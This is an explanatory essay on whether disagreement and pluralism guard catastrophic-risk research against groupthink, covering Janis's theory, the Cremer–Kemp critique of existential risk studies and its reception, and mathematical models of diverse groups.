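# Does disagreement protect catastrophic-risk research against groupthink?

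## What groupthink is and why catastrophic-risk research may be prone to it

Catastrophic-risk research is the study of events that could kill a large share of humanity or end civilisation, such as nuclear war, a very lethal pandemic, an asteroid impact or the loss of human control over artificial intelligence. The part that deals with extinction and permanent collapse is called existential risk studies. Groupthink occurs when a group drifts into agreement without testing the alternatives, because its members value unity or share the same assumptions. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry found groupthink in British pandemic planning, and some researchers fear it in catastrophic-risk research too. They propose pluralism as a safeguard, which means deliberately supporting several methods, disciplines or value systems in one field. Others answer that dissent is often vague or partisan, and that it can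 delay necessary action.

The question matters more here than in most sciences because events so rarely reveal a mistake. A weather forecaster can check a forecast for tomorrow within a day, but estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check even after a century. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe at 1% per century, another puts it at 10%, and an onlooker thinks them equally likely to be right. If a century passes without a catastrophe, the onlooker should still give the 10% estimate a 48% chance of being right. Ten years without one would lower that chance from 50% by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be no researchers left to learn from it. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once", a line quoted in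 *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of how researchers quantify such risks.

### Janis's theory

The social critic William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in the 1950s (Pol, Bridgman and Cummings, 2022, *The forgotten 'immortalizer'*). Its present meaning comes from the social psychologist Irving Janis, who wanted to know why clever people make terrible decisions together. His *Groupthink* began as a magazine article in 1971, which he turned into a book in 1972 and revised in 1982. Janis studied the records of several American failures: the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted them with two decisions he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

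The Bay of Pigs invasion is the clearest example of what Irving Janis meant by groupthink. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, objected strongly to the invasion in a memorandum but barely raised his objections in the meetings. The president's brother took him aside at a party and told him that the decision was made and that he should stop pushing. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the inner circle. At the crucial meeting, Kennedy asked the members for their votes one at a time but did not call on Schlesinger. So the group never had to answer the objections, even though some of them were in writing.

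Janis described groupthink as a causal chain in which certain conditions make members seek agreement for its own sake, this produces visible symptoms, and the symptoms lead to faults in how the group decides. In 1972 he named four conditions: the group is cohesive, it has cut itself off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favoured option, and it has no methodical procedure for weighing options. The 1982 revision added three more: members have similar backgrounds and ideology, they are under high stress from an outside threat, and they have low self-esteem, for instance after a recent failure.

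Groupthink has eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They also pressure doubters, censor themselves, mistake silence for unanimity, and appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep bad news from the leader. These symptoms lead to seven faults in how the group makes decisions. It considers too few alternatives and too few objectives, neglects the risks of its preferred course, never reconsiders rejected options, searches poorly for information, favours information that suits it, and makes no contingency plans.

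Janis thought that members of a close group stop criticising, even in their own heads, mainly because they come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, rather than because they fear punishment. Schlesinger doesn't fit this account well, since he still disagreed but kept quiet.

### How the theory has fared

Groupthink theory is far more popular than its evidence warrants. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the case studies and eleven laboratory experiments and found little support for cohesion, the condition that Janis thought most important. Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated the group dynamics behind ten historical decisions. In their data, faults of structure and procedure strongly predicted agreement-seeking, while cohesion and a stressful situation hardly did. Clark McCauley classed six of eight decisions as groupthink, but all eight groups were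 cohesive, so cohesion did not distinguish the good decisions from the bad. A pooled analysis of nine laboratory experiments found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. In some experiments the effect was reversed, with more self-censorship in the less cohesive groups.

Newer work has not restored support for the idea that cohesion contributes to groupthink. Ritter, Pritz and colleagues (2023), in *In no uncertain terms*, paid some groups a bonus for choosing together and found that those groups picked the best option as reliably as the rest. They suspect that their task was too easy to reveal a difference, so this is weak evidence either way.

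The evidence is stronger for Janis's predictions about leadership and procedure. Four of the five experiments on leadership that Esser covered supported Janis. Broadly, groups under a directive or power-seeking leader brought up fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. The fifth experiment had mixed results. Three of four experiments on procedure also supported his prediction. The jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met five of the seven conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers who studied the jury attributed this mainly to its methodical way of working.

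The evidence is weakest for the last step, from groupthink to bad decisions. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in a quarter of a century. Few of the experiments produced the poor decisions supposed to mark groupthink, and hardly any of the studies, experimental or not, found the full pattern. Esser judges the evidence more favorably, but some of the support he cites is fragile. In his own experiment, cohesive groups without a proper procedure made the worst decisions, but this result emerged only after he and his co-author re-sorted the groups by how cohesive the members said they felt. A study of 19 international crises, co-written by Janis, did find that more procedural faults went with worse outcomes, but anyone who rates a famous crisis is likely to know how it ended, which could bias the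 rating.

Aldag, a longtime sceptic, would drop the theory altogether. In *Groupthink* (2022), he points to a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* (2022) notes that there is also no evidence that the symptoms come from one underlying condition. Turner and Pratkanis note the irony that scholars so uncritically accepted a theory about uncritical agreement.

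Four proposed causes of groupthink seem worth keeping: insulation from outsiders, a leader who reveals a preference early, the lack of a procedure for deciding and, on weaker evidence, members who are too alike. Even these findings concern small groups making decisions. A research field is more loosely organized, with people who may never meet writing papers over many years, and nobody has shown that groupthink as Janis described it occurs there.

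### Three troubles with one name

Someone who accuses a research field of groupthink may mean any of three things, and they need different cures.

Pressure to conform is closest to what Janis meant by groupthink. People keep their doubts private, or defer to colleagues who seem to know better. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished 2018 study in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people. The experts disputed that it could ever happen. When Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why it could not, and asked what properties such a disease would need, most of them arrived at broadly similar answers. One still called it impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always suffice. None would let Manheim quote them, because they feared for their reputations. However, a persistent interviewer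 can create agreement as well as uncover it. Groups can counter pressure to conform by collecting answers anonymously, having members write down their estimates before the discussion starts, and having the chair speak last.

Encouraging people to voice views they are holding back doesn't help when the problem is shared training and assumptions, because nobody is holding anything back. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) gives the example of members of a political party, who will interpret new data in the same way whether or not they talk to each other. Asking such people to work independently repeats the same error, so the group needs to bring in people who learned different things.

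Dependence on the same data or funders is a separate problem. Two scientists with nothing else in common will still make the same errors if both rely on one flawed dataset. A shared funder can have a similar effect by deciding which questions get studied, so hiring from a new discipline changes little if the same foundation pays the newcomer. The remedy is new data, separately built models and other sources of funding.

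Shared training and shared data both produce correlated errors, and the arithmetic of these is unforgiving. If *n* experts each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, then the average of their estimates has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

With independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance of the experts' average estimate shrinks towards zero as their number grows. With ρ = 0.3, it is 0.37σ² for ten experts and 0.31σ² for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.3σ². The average of a thousand such experts is about as precise as that of between three and four independent ones, though their close agreement will look like strong evidence.

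### Differing and saying so

The cures just listed call for different kinds of diversity. Diversity of identity means differences in traits such as age, gender and culture. Diversity of discipline means differences in training, and diversity of method means differences in how people get their answers, such as from a computer model, a survey or the historical record. Bang and Frith distinguish diversity of identity from functional diversity, more often called "cognitive diversity", which means differences in how people represent and approach a problem. Diversity of identity can increase functional diversity, since people with different lives draw on different experience, but two people of different sex and nationality who took the same degree may reason in exactly the same way.

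Researchers can also disagree about values, and more data will not settle those disagreements. Two researchers who agree on the probability of every catastrophe can still disagree about which to prevent, because only one of them thinks extinction is vastly worse than the death of 90% of people.

People can differ in all these ways without disagreeing, because disagreement happens only when they say that they differ. Kennedy's advisers differed a great deal but rarely said so. Bang and Frith describe a common way for a mixed group to lose what its members know. The discussion dwells on facts that everybody already has, while a fact that only one member has goes unmentioned.

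Disagreement can be about a particular result or about method, meaning what counts as evidence. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the minority view. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group, and Janis wanted at least one at every meeting held to weigh policy options. A red team is a group of outsiders whose job is to find faults in the evidence and plans. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study after agreeing on what would test their views.

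### Why catastrophic-risk research is exposed

Beard and colleagues collected 66 sources that give a probability for some existential hazard. They graded the methods behind these estimates, and other methods the field might use, on a four-point scale. The grades are their own informal judgement.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High |
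| Simple ("toy") models and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how a system could fail) | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Opinions weighted by track record or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts, often in several rounds | High/medium | Medium | Low |
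| Bayesian networks (linked conditional probabilities) | High/medium | High | Low |
| Large scientific models, adapted to extreme cases | High | High | Very low |

The field consists mostly of small groups that need easy methods, and the easy methods are the weak ones. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence, which many in the field considered the most serious hazard. Nobody had yet used Bayesian networks to study existential risk directly.

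A clear method does not guarantee a stable answer either. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. The model multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. One geophysicist concluded that the probability of a severe solar storm lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

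The historical record does little to settle such disputes. An asteroid strike with a yearly probability of 0.4% has about a two-in-three chance of not happening in any given century, so a hundred years without one is weak evidence about how likely strikes are. A catastrophe that would have wiped out humanity cannot appear in the record at all, however likely it was, because nobody would have survived to observe it.

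The research community is also small. Beard and colleagues name four institutes at its core, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and a few philanthropic foundations have supplied much of the money. Organisers often hand out opinion surveys at conferences, where respondents can influence one another. Beard and colleagues doubt that even anonymous online surveys would get independent answers from such a close-knit group.

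By 2020, the field used a variety of methods but had little of the criticism and disagreement that are supposed to make variety useful. This is Beard and colleagues' most awkward finding for pluralists. Researchers kept citing poor estimates when better ones existed. For example, one figure for the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions was widely used in the field, although it was higher than most others and many volcanologists thought it too pessimistic. Beard and colleagues attribute this to researchers' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible and setting out their reasoning invites others to find mistakes.

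The claims that this disagreement exposes blind spots and that it stalls action both need testing. Beard and colleagues lean toward the first when they oppose a proposal to hand the results of every method to a single expert panel, which they think would blend the perspectives and lose what was distinct in each. In support of the second, Janis conceded that open objections could lead to long and harmful debates in a crisis that needs a quick answer, and Bang and Frith warn that a very mixed group sometimes reaches no decision at all. Evidence for the first claim would be a case in which dissenters found an error that the majority had missed and would not soon have found alone. Evidence for the second would be a case in which an argument caused a harmful delay without improving the decision.

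## The dispute over pluralism in existential risk studies

The complaint that existential risk studies is too uniform came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp attacked the field's founding ideas, its methods and its reliance on a few rich donors. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, so they were criticising their own colleagues and, quite possibly, the people who would decide their next grants.

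### A young field with few donors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a book he edited with Milan Ćirković in 2008 introduced "global catastrophic risk". Around ten documents using either term appeared in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). The philosopher Huw Price, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, according to the centre's page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many decided that preventing human extinction was one of the best ways.

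Much of the money came from technology fortunes. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin supported its $25 million programme on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up with Cari Tuna, gave the Future of Humanity Institute more than $14 million. In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp found grants in Open Philanthropy's database of $37 million for global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for risks from AI, not all of them existential. One foundation was therefore choosing many of the questions the field studied.

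Cremer recalls in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that effective altruists funded, staffed and drove existential risk studies. By 2021, she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense". They hoped criticism would make room for other approaches.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, a mixture of three beliefs that they find above all in Bostrom's papers. Transhumanism is the view that it would be good to explore posthuman forms of life, which might be far longer and happier than ours. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being in the universe, so a happy person a million years from now counts as much as one alive today. Strong longtermism is the view that, for at least some decisions, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far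 future. Anyone who accepts all three will regard the failure to build a vast high-technology civilisation as one of the worst things that could happen. Cremer and Kemp concede that not every publication drawing on the approach explicitly supports all of it, but they find many of its elements in the most widely read ones.

They think these values are built into the definition of the subject. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently ruin most of its chances of developing in a desirable way. He counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. A world where people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would therefore be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

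The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential risk more vaguely, as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before deciding, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is, and that vague wording only hides the values involved. Their example is less convincing: they see no reason why somebody who cares about virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a long future without industry. A commenter on the EA Forum answered that such a future might mean nearly half of all children dying, which people with ordinary values would also hate.

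The evidence that techno-utopians are a minority is weaker than Cremer and Kemp's confidence suggests. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, and total utilitarians can be only some of those. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. That survey covers only members, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many other people would accept some of the association's views. They are probably right that few people would rank technological stagnation alongside extinction. They also grant that an unpopular view may be true, and object mainly to relying on a single view.

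### The mistakes they blame on it

Bostrom's arithmetic shows how much depends on the values. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist if humanity survives. The expected number of future people is then 10⁵², so cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is worth 10³² lives. No benefit to the people alive now could be as large. But nobody can measure a change in probability that small, and the result depends entirely on a guess about the distant future.

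Cremer and Kemp also object to how the field assesses risk. Its best-known authors take a list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI and asteroids, and ask whether each could wipe out humanity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also considers how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. By that approach, even a fairly small volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it knocked out infrastructure on which much of the world depends. Cremer and Kemp argue that searching for a single hazard that kills everyone also favours speculative dangers, because it is easier to tell a complete story when few data constrain it. Their main example was AI. That part of the argument is weaker now, because the case for worrying about AI has become much less speculative since they wrote, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

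Cremer and Kemp's complaint about technology has held up better. Researchers in the field usually assumed that nobody could stop a dangerous technology, so they recommended "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to risky ones. Cremer and Kemp asked why this should be easier than a ban. They pointed to the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed such research. They also noticed that the same researchers were often willing to stop risky biological experiments, and suspected that they made an exception for AI because it is central to the techno-utopian vision.

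Finally, Cremer and Kemp worry about what people will do in the name of survival. Bostrom has discussed worldwide real-time surveillance, including wearable cameras and microphones for every citizen, as a defence against technologies that could wreck civilisation. They think an aspiring autocrat could make good use of the argument, though they don't accuse Bostrom of wanting a dictatorship.

Cremer and Kemp propose to separate the scientific study of catastrophes and extinction from the ethics of how bad extinction would be and which futures are worth having. This is their most useful suggestion, because two people who disagree about the value of posthumans could still check each other's estimates. They also want researchers to state their assumptions openly and borrow methods from disaster research and climate science. They want the field to recruit people with different values and training,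 which they defend with a formal result about diverse groups by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Finally, citizens' assemblies would have to approve the field's policy recommendations. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field must now "converge on a trustworthy methodology", which is odd given that they argue for variety.

### Pressure before publication

Cremer described the paper's history in a post on the EA Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021). The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many engaged with its arguments and improved it. But others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely out of fear that it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some of the same people insisted that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism.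 Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Other effective altruists told them privately that they agreed, but asked not to be named.

Funders replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to help pay for more critical work. A funder named Nick wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned the authors about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a grant-maker, invited applications for critiques.

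These replies don't refute Cremer's account. She had written that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified, and people can censor themselves without any threat from a funder. The infectious-disease experts who would not let David Manheim quote them behaved similarly. But Cremer's account gives only one side and identifies none of the people who applied the pressure, so outsiders cannot check it. She reports no withdrawn grant, and Open Book Publishers later reprinted her paper with Kemp in a volume. As evidence of groupthink, the episode supports the claim that people feared speaking openly much better than the claim that they were punished for it.

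A commenter called Rubi offered another explanation for the hostility, that the paper was poorly argued. In Rubi's view, it took on too much at once and often asserted claims with a citation or two instead of arguing for them. Rubi found it hard to believe that none of 20 reviewers had supplied an argument for differential technological development, and noted that Cremer and Kemp never discuss how a democratic process could include future generations. Both complaints are fair. Rubi also said it is fine for people to lose funding over poor criticism, but admitted that it is hard to tell a bad argument from an unwelcome one when the judges share the prevailing view. That difficulty is a good reason to have more than one funder.

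In the post, Cremer called for breaking up the big funding bodies and giving ordinary members of the movement more control over grants. The show notes of a podcast, Critiques of EA (2023), link to a rebuttal titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Donors can refuse to give members that control, and Cremer offers no answer to this in the post.

### The Statement on Pluralism

In May 2023, the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER held a workshop on pluralism. Eighteen attendees signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023), which appeared that August. Gideon Futerman of Oxford was its principal author, and Cremer and Kemp did not sign it. The signatories disagree about what an existential risk is, how useful probability forecasts are, how much a single historical case can prove, and whether worries about unknown climate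 feedbacks count as evidence, but they all believe the field is better off with all of these views in it.

Pluralists first argue that the evidence is too thin to decide between approaches, so the field should hedge by backing several. This is sound only to the extent that the approaches can fail independently. Five research programmes that all rely on the same survey of experts provide little hedge, because a flaw in the survey would affect all of them.

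They also expect disagreement to produce ideas that none of them would have had alone, and to keep the field from settling too early on one course of action. This is their most relevant claim about groupthink, but they give no example of such a discovery. Futerman suggested one in the comments. He thought the field would have considered pausing AI development much sooner if it had been discussing geoengineering and AI together. Cremer and Kemp had pressed for that option in 2021, so dissenters had at least raised an idea that the majority had neglected. Futerman gives no evidence that the majority changed its mind because of them.

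The two remaining arguments have little to do with accuracy. Reducing risk is partly political, and a varied community can build wider coalitions, whose members may support the same measure for different reasons. The signatories also want several ethical theories represented, since nobody can be certain which is right. One could accept both arguments and still doubt that pluralism prevents errors, because a broad coalition can misjudge the size of a risk as easily as a narrow one.

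The signatories acknowledge that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict, require the most influential people to give up some power, and make it harder for the field to converge quickly, "including around prioritisation". They think it is worth these drawbacks, but they don't say how long the field should go on disagreeing when a decision is due, or whether an urgent danger would change their view. Opponents who fear that dissent delays action could cite this passage in support.

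The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that Seth Baum directs, has published its own statement, which is narrower and easier to apply. It concentrates on ethics, and its main example is a paper by Andrea Owe, who wants humanity to spread flourishing ecosystems across the cosmos. Baum and his co-signatories welcome many ethical views but reject any that favour increasing the risk of catastrophe, though they think even these can be instructive. They say that in joint papers with Owe they leave open the choice between ecosystems and welfare and write about what they agree on. But their example adds only a little to the field's range of views, because Owe, like the utilitarians, gives distant places and times equal weight and wants to maximise value across the universe, though she disagrees with them about what to maximise.

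### What the critics got right

Many readers of the EA Forum disliked the *Statement on Pluralism*. It scored 29 in their votes, while a comment attacking it, by a user called quinn, scored 59. Quinn accused the signatories of "applause-lighting", or praising something that sounds good without committing to anything, and asked for a list of which neglected views deserve another look and which deserve neglect.

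John Halstead, whose work on climate change Cremer and Kemp had criticised, developed the objection. He argued that if differences are a strength, the field should recruit homophobes and people who want China to invade Taiwan. The signatories don't want that, so in his view they must believe that some kinds of diversity are good and others bad. Everybody already believes this, he argued, so the statement has no content without a criterion for which kinds are good. He said he had repeatedly seen people praise diversity in general, then retreat in the comments or not answer when he gave counterexamples, only for the general claim to reappear later in a new post.

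Futerman agreed that pluralism needs limits and did not want racists or homophobes in the community. He thought that a more pluralistic community would be better placed to settle its own boundaries later, and said that the text had to be vague for such different people to sign it. This doesn't answer the objection, because somebody has to decide who belongs to the community before it can decide anything, and a funder with one grant to give cannot wait for it to settle its boundaries.

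An example shows why the criterion matters. Suppose a field supports five independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A sixth independent approach with the same chance raises this to 74%. One with only a 1% chance adds about a third of a percentage point, but takes a sixth of the budget if all six are funded equally. A sixth approach that is right exactly when the first one is adds nothing.

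Pluralists could adopt a criterion like this and prefer competent people whose data, training and funders differ from those of people already in the field. It would give no reason to include the homophobes in Halstead's example, because their opinion of gay people has no bearing on pandemics. It would favour some of the work Futerman listed when quinn pressed him for specifics, such as studies of vulnerability, maps of how one failure causes another, and investigations of the organisations that create the risks. It would not settle whose values should count, because independence from other people's errors is not relevant to that question.

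The charge of political bias is partly right. Another commenter, Larks, said that effective altruism and the existential risk movement were overwhelmingly left wing and asked how to attract conservatives. Futerman answered that party labels were too crude, and suggested a theory of existential risk drawing on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. Halstead found it strange that the signatories had stressed the political side of risk reduction but overlooked such an obvious gap. He was right, since the signatories include geography, class, culture, gender, race and ability among the kinds of diversity they want more of, but not political ideology, which GCRI includes.

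Halstead then overreached by saying that the "heterodox" approaches associated with CSER mainly aim to make effective altruism part of Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement. Futerman replied with examples of CSER's work on classifying catastrophes and on governance, and denied that he or Kemp wanted this. Halstead's evidence was a guess about what the two would like and the fact that one Cambridge economist had written with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, which is no basis for describing a research centre.

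His better argument was that if effective altruists became more like everyone else, their own meetings would be more varied, but the world would have one less distinctive way of thinking about doing good. He estimated that effective altruism makes up less than 1% of social movements that try to do good, and that most of the rest share a broadly left-wing outlook. Futerman replied that the statement concerns an academic field, in which effective altruists would be one group among several. That reply works only if the new groups can join the field without competing with effective altruists for the same jobs and grants.

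The most damaging objection came from a commenter who knew CSER's internal discussions and did not object to its purpose. The commenter wrote that outsiders tend to associate the centre with one activist kind of heterodoxy, but much of CSER is indifferent to it or disagrees with it, and participants in full-group discussions regularly reject it as a majority position. According to the commenter, its advocates are more assertive, so they crowd out quieter dissenters and make it harder for other unorthodox views to thrive. A community that invites many views could therefore end up hearing only the orthodox view and its most assertive alternative.

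Futerman accepted this and counted himself among the loud people. He proposed spreading the power to award money, and elsewhere in the discussion he suggested a lottery among all proposals that meet a certain standard. A lottery would help quiet people because nobody can win one by arguing, but someone would still have to set the standard.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to approve policy, and the signatories want more respect for people outside the usual circle of experts and for careful publication, including peer review. Halstead asked what should happen if a majority of citizens rejected climate science and voted to repeal every climate policy. Futerman conceded that there was a tension he had not worked out.

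### Has the field become more varied?

By 2024, researchers could endorse the general idea of pluralism without committing to any specific change. In a statement published by CSER (2024) that March, 27 researchers and supporters called for "contrasting views" and for everyone to have a say in how society responds to threats. They recalled eminent academics who had wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions would starve, and whose campaigns did great harm to people judged unfit to make their own decisions about having children. Both Kemp and Ord signed, although Kemp had attacked Ord's book. The signatories proposed no change to who gets funded or who makes decisions.

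The best data on membership come from Jehn and colleagues, who searched for every document that mentions existential or global catastrophic risk and sorted the relevant ones into ten clusters by shared references. General conceptual work and governance dominated before 2010. Since then research has spread across more topics, including food security after a global disaster, a cluster that began in 2015. AI is the largest topic, followed by climate change, while nuclear war has no cluster of its own.

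The field's researchers have changed less than its topics. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors are men, judging by first names, as are the ten most prolific. Most of the spread in topics came before the dispute, so pluralists can't take much credit for it. The data end in July 2024 and miss people who study catastrophes without using the field's vocabulary, among whom one might expect to find the outsiders. The review is not neutral, since Jehn signed the Statement on Pluralism and Kemp is a co-author of the review, but its findings give their cause little support.

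Some recent work uses the kind of methods Cremer and Kemp had asked for. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) connects the field with research on systemic risk, which deals with failures that spread from one part of a system to others. Kemp wrote it with Anders Sandberg, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, and others. This collaboration between people from both institutes is encouraging, but one article doesn't show that the field as a whole works differently.

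Funding seems to have changed the least, although no later count is comparable to the one Cremer and Kemp made in 2021. CSER, the institution outsiders most associate with dissent, received a $1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity launched by a donation from Musk. The institute's support paid for a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. By May 2026 the University of Cambridge was introducing S.M. Amadae as the centre's new director.

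## Mathematical models of diverse research communities

Cremer and Kemp argued for a more varied field partly by citing a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Other models describe people who average their estimates, or scientists who learn from each other's experiments. Diversity can help in all of these models, but only under certain conditions, which catastrophic-risk research partly meets.

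### Averaging estimates

When a group estimates a number by taking the average of its members' guesses,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses.

Hong and Page call this the diversity prediction theorem. The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean, so it measures how much the members disagree. The equation holds for any set of numbers. In these examples the true value is 10.

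| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 14 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 6, 13, 17 | 24.67 | 20.67 | 4 |
| 12, 13, 14 and 0 | 32.25 | 32.19 | 0.06 |
| 12, 13, 14 and 20 | 32.25 | 9.69 | 22.56 |

The people who guessed 6, 13 and 17 were individually less accurate than those who guessed 12, 13 and 14, but their average was more accurate. The guess of 6 was too low, which cancelled part of the error from the two guesses that were too high.

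It doesn't follow that a group should add bad guesses for the sake of variety. In the last two rows, a newcomer joins the first group and misses by 10, much more than anyone already there. Both guesses make the group more diverse, but the guess of 0 almost eliminates the group's error, while the guess of 20 more than doubles it. A fourth guess improves this group's average if it lies between −11 and 13, but someone would have to know the answer already to work out that range.

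*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which the variance more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. Romaniega criticises Page for saying in a lecture that a crowd needs low diversity to go badly wrong. A very diverse crowd can also be very wrong if its members are inaccurate enough individually. Page has put the point correctly elsewhere, writing that picking the three most diverse people for a group makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

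Estimates of catastrophic risk can also differ by orders of magnitude, so the choice of average can greatly affect the result. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some disaster at one in a million, one in a thousand and one in ten. The ordinary average is about 3.4%, nearly all of it due to the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.05%. The theorem holds whether the estimates are treated as probabilities or as orders of magnitude, so researchers can't use it to choose between the two averages.

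Averaging also reduces only the errors that experts don't share. In the earlier formula for correlated errors, shared errors make up a fraction ρ of each expert's error variance σ².

The best mathematical case for pluralism is that one independent outsider can reduce a group's error more than many additional experts whose errors are correlated. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6. The average of a hundred experts' estimates then has an error variance of 0.604σ², which makes it about as precise as the average of 1.7 independent experts. Another hundred experts would lower the variance only to 0.602σ². Adding one outsider with independent errors and the same variance to the original hundred could lower it to 0.38σ², and even an outsider with twice that variance could lower it to 0.46σ².

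The outsider has this effect only if the group gives her enough weight, about 38% if her errors are of the usual size. If she counts as one voice among 101, the variance falls only to 0.59σ². A field that recruits dissenters but still takes a simple average or a vote can therefore gain almost nothing. Researchers also can't measure ρ for estimates of extinction risk, because they can't observe the errors, so they have to infer it from shared data, training and assumptions.

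### Diverse problem-solvers against the best ones

Hong and Page (2004) studied groups that search for an answer together in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated their simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The possible answers are 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points are better answers. Each problem-solver has three different numbers from 1 to 12 in a set order, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the numbers 12, 4 and 5 looks 12 points ahead and moves there if that point is higher. She then tries 4 points ahead, then 5, then 12 again, and stops when none of the three takes her higher. Her score is the average height she reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

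Group members work in relay, each searching until she is stuck and then handing over to the next, until nobody can improve the answer. Grim and colleagues compared the nine solvers with the best individual scores against nine chosen at random, on 1,000 rings. The random group reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the group of best solvers, and did better on 97.6% of the rings.

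As a group, the best solvers lose to random ones because they are alike. On one ring, all nine of the best solvers used both 4 and 12, and together they used only five different numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. Nine random solvers would typically use about eleven of the twelve possible numbers.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that it was false as stated, though Page described it as true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true. In her counterexample, two second-best answers tie, and the group moves between them without ever finding the best one. The theorem holds if there are no ties, but Thompson considers that version trivial because it assumes that no solver can always find the best answer alone and that all of them together always can. It follows directly that the whole group beats any one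 member.

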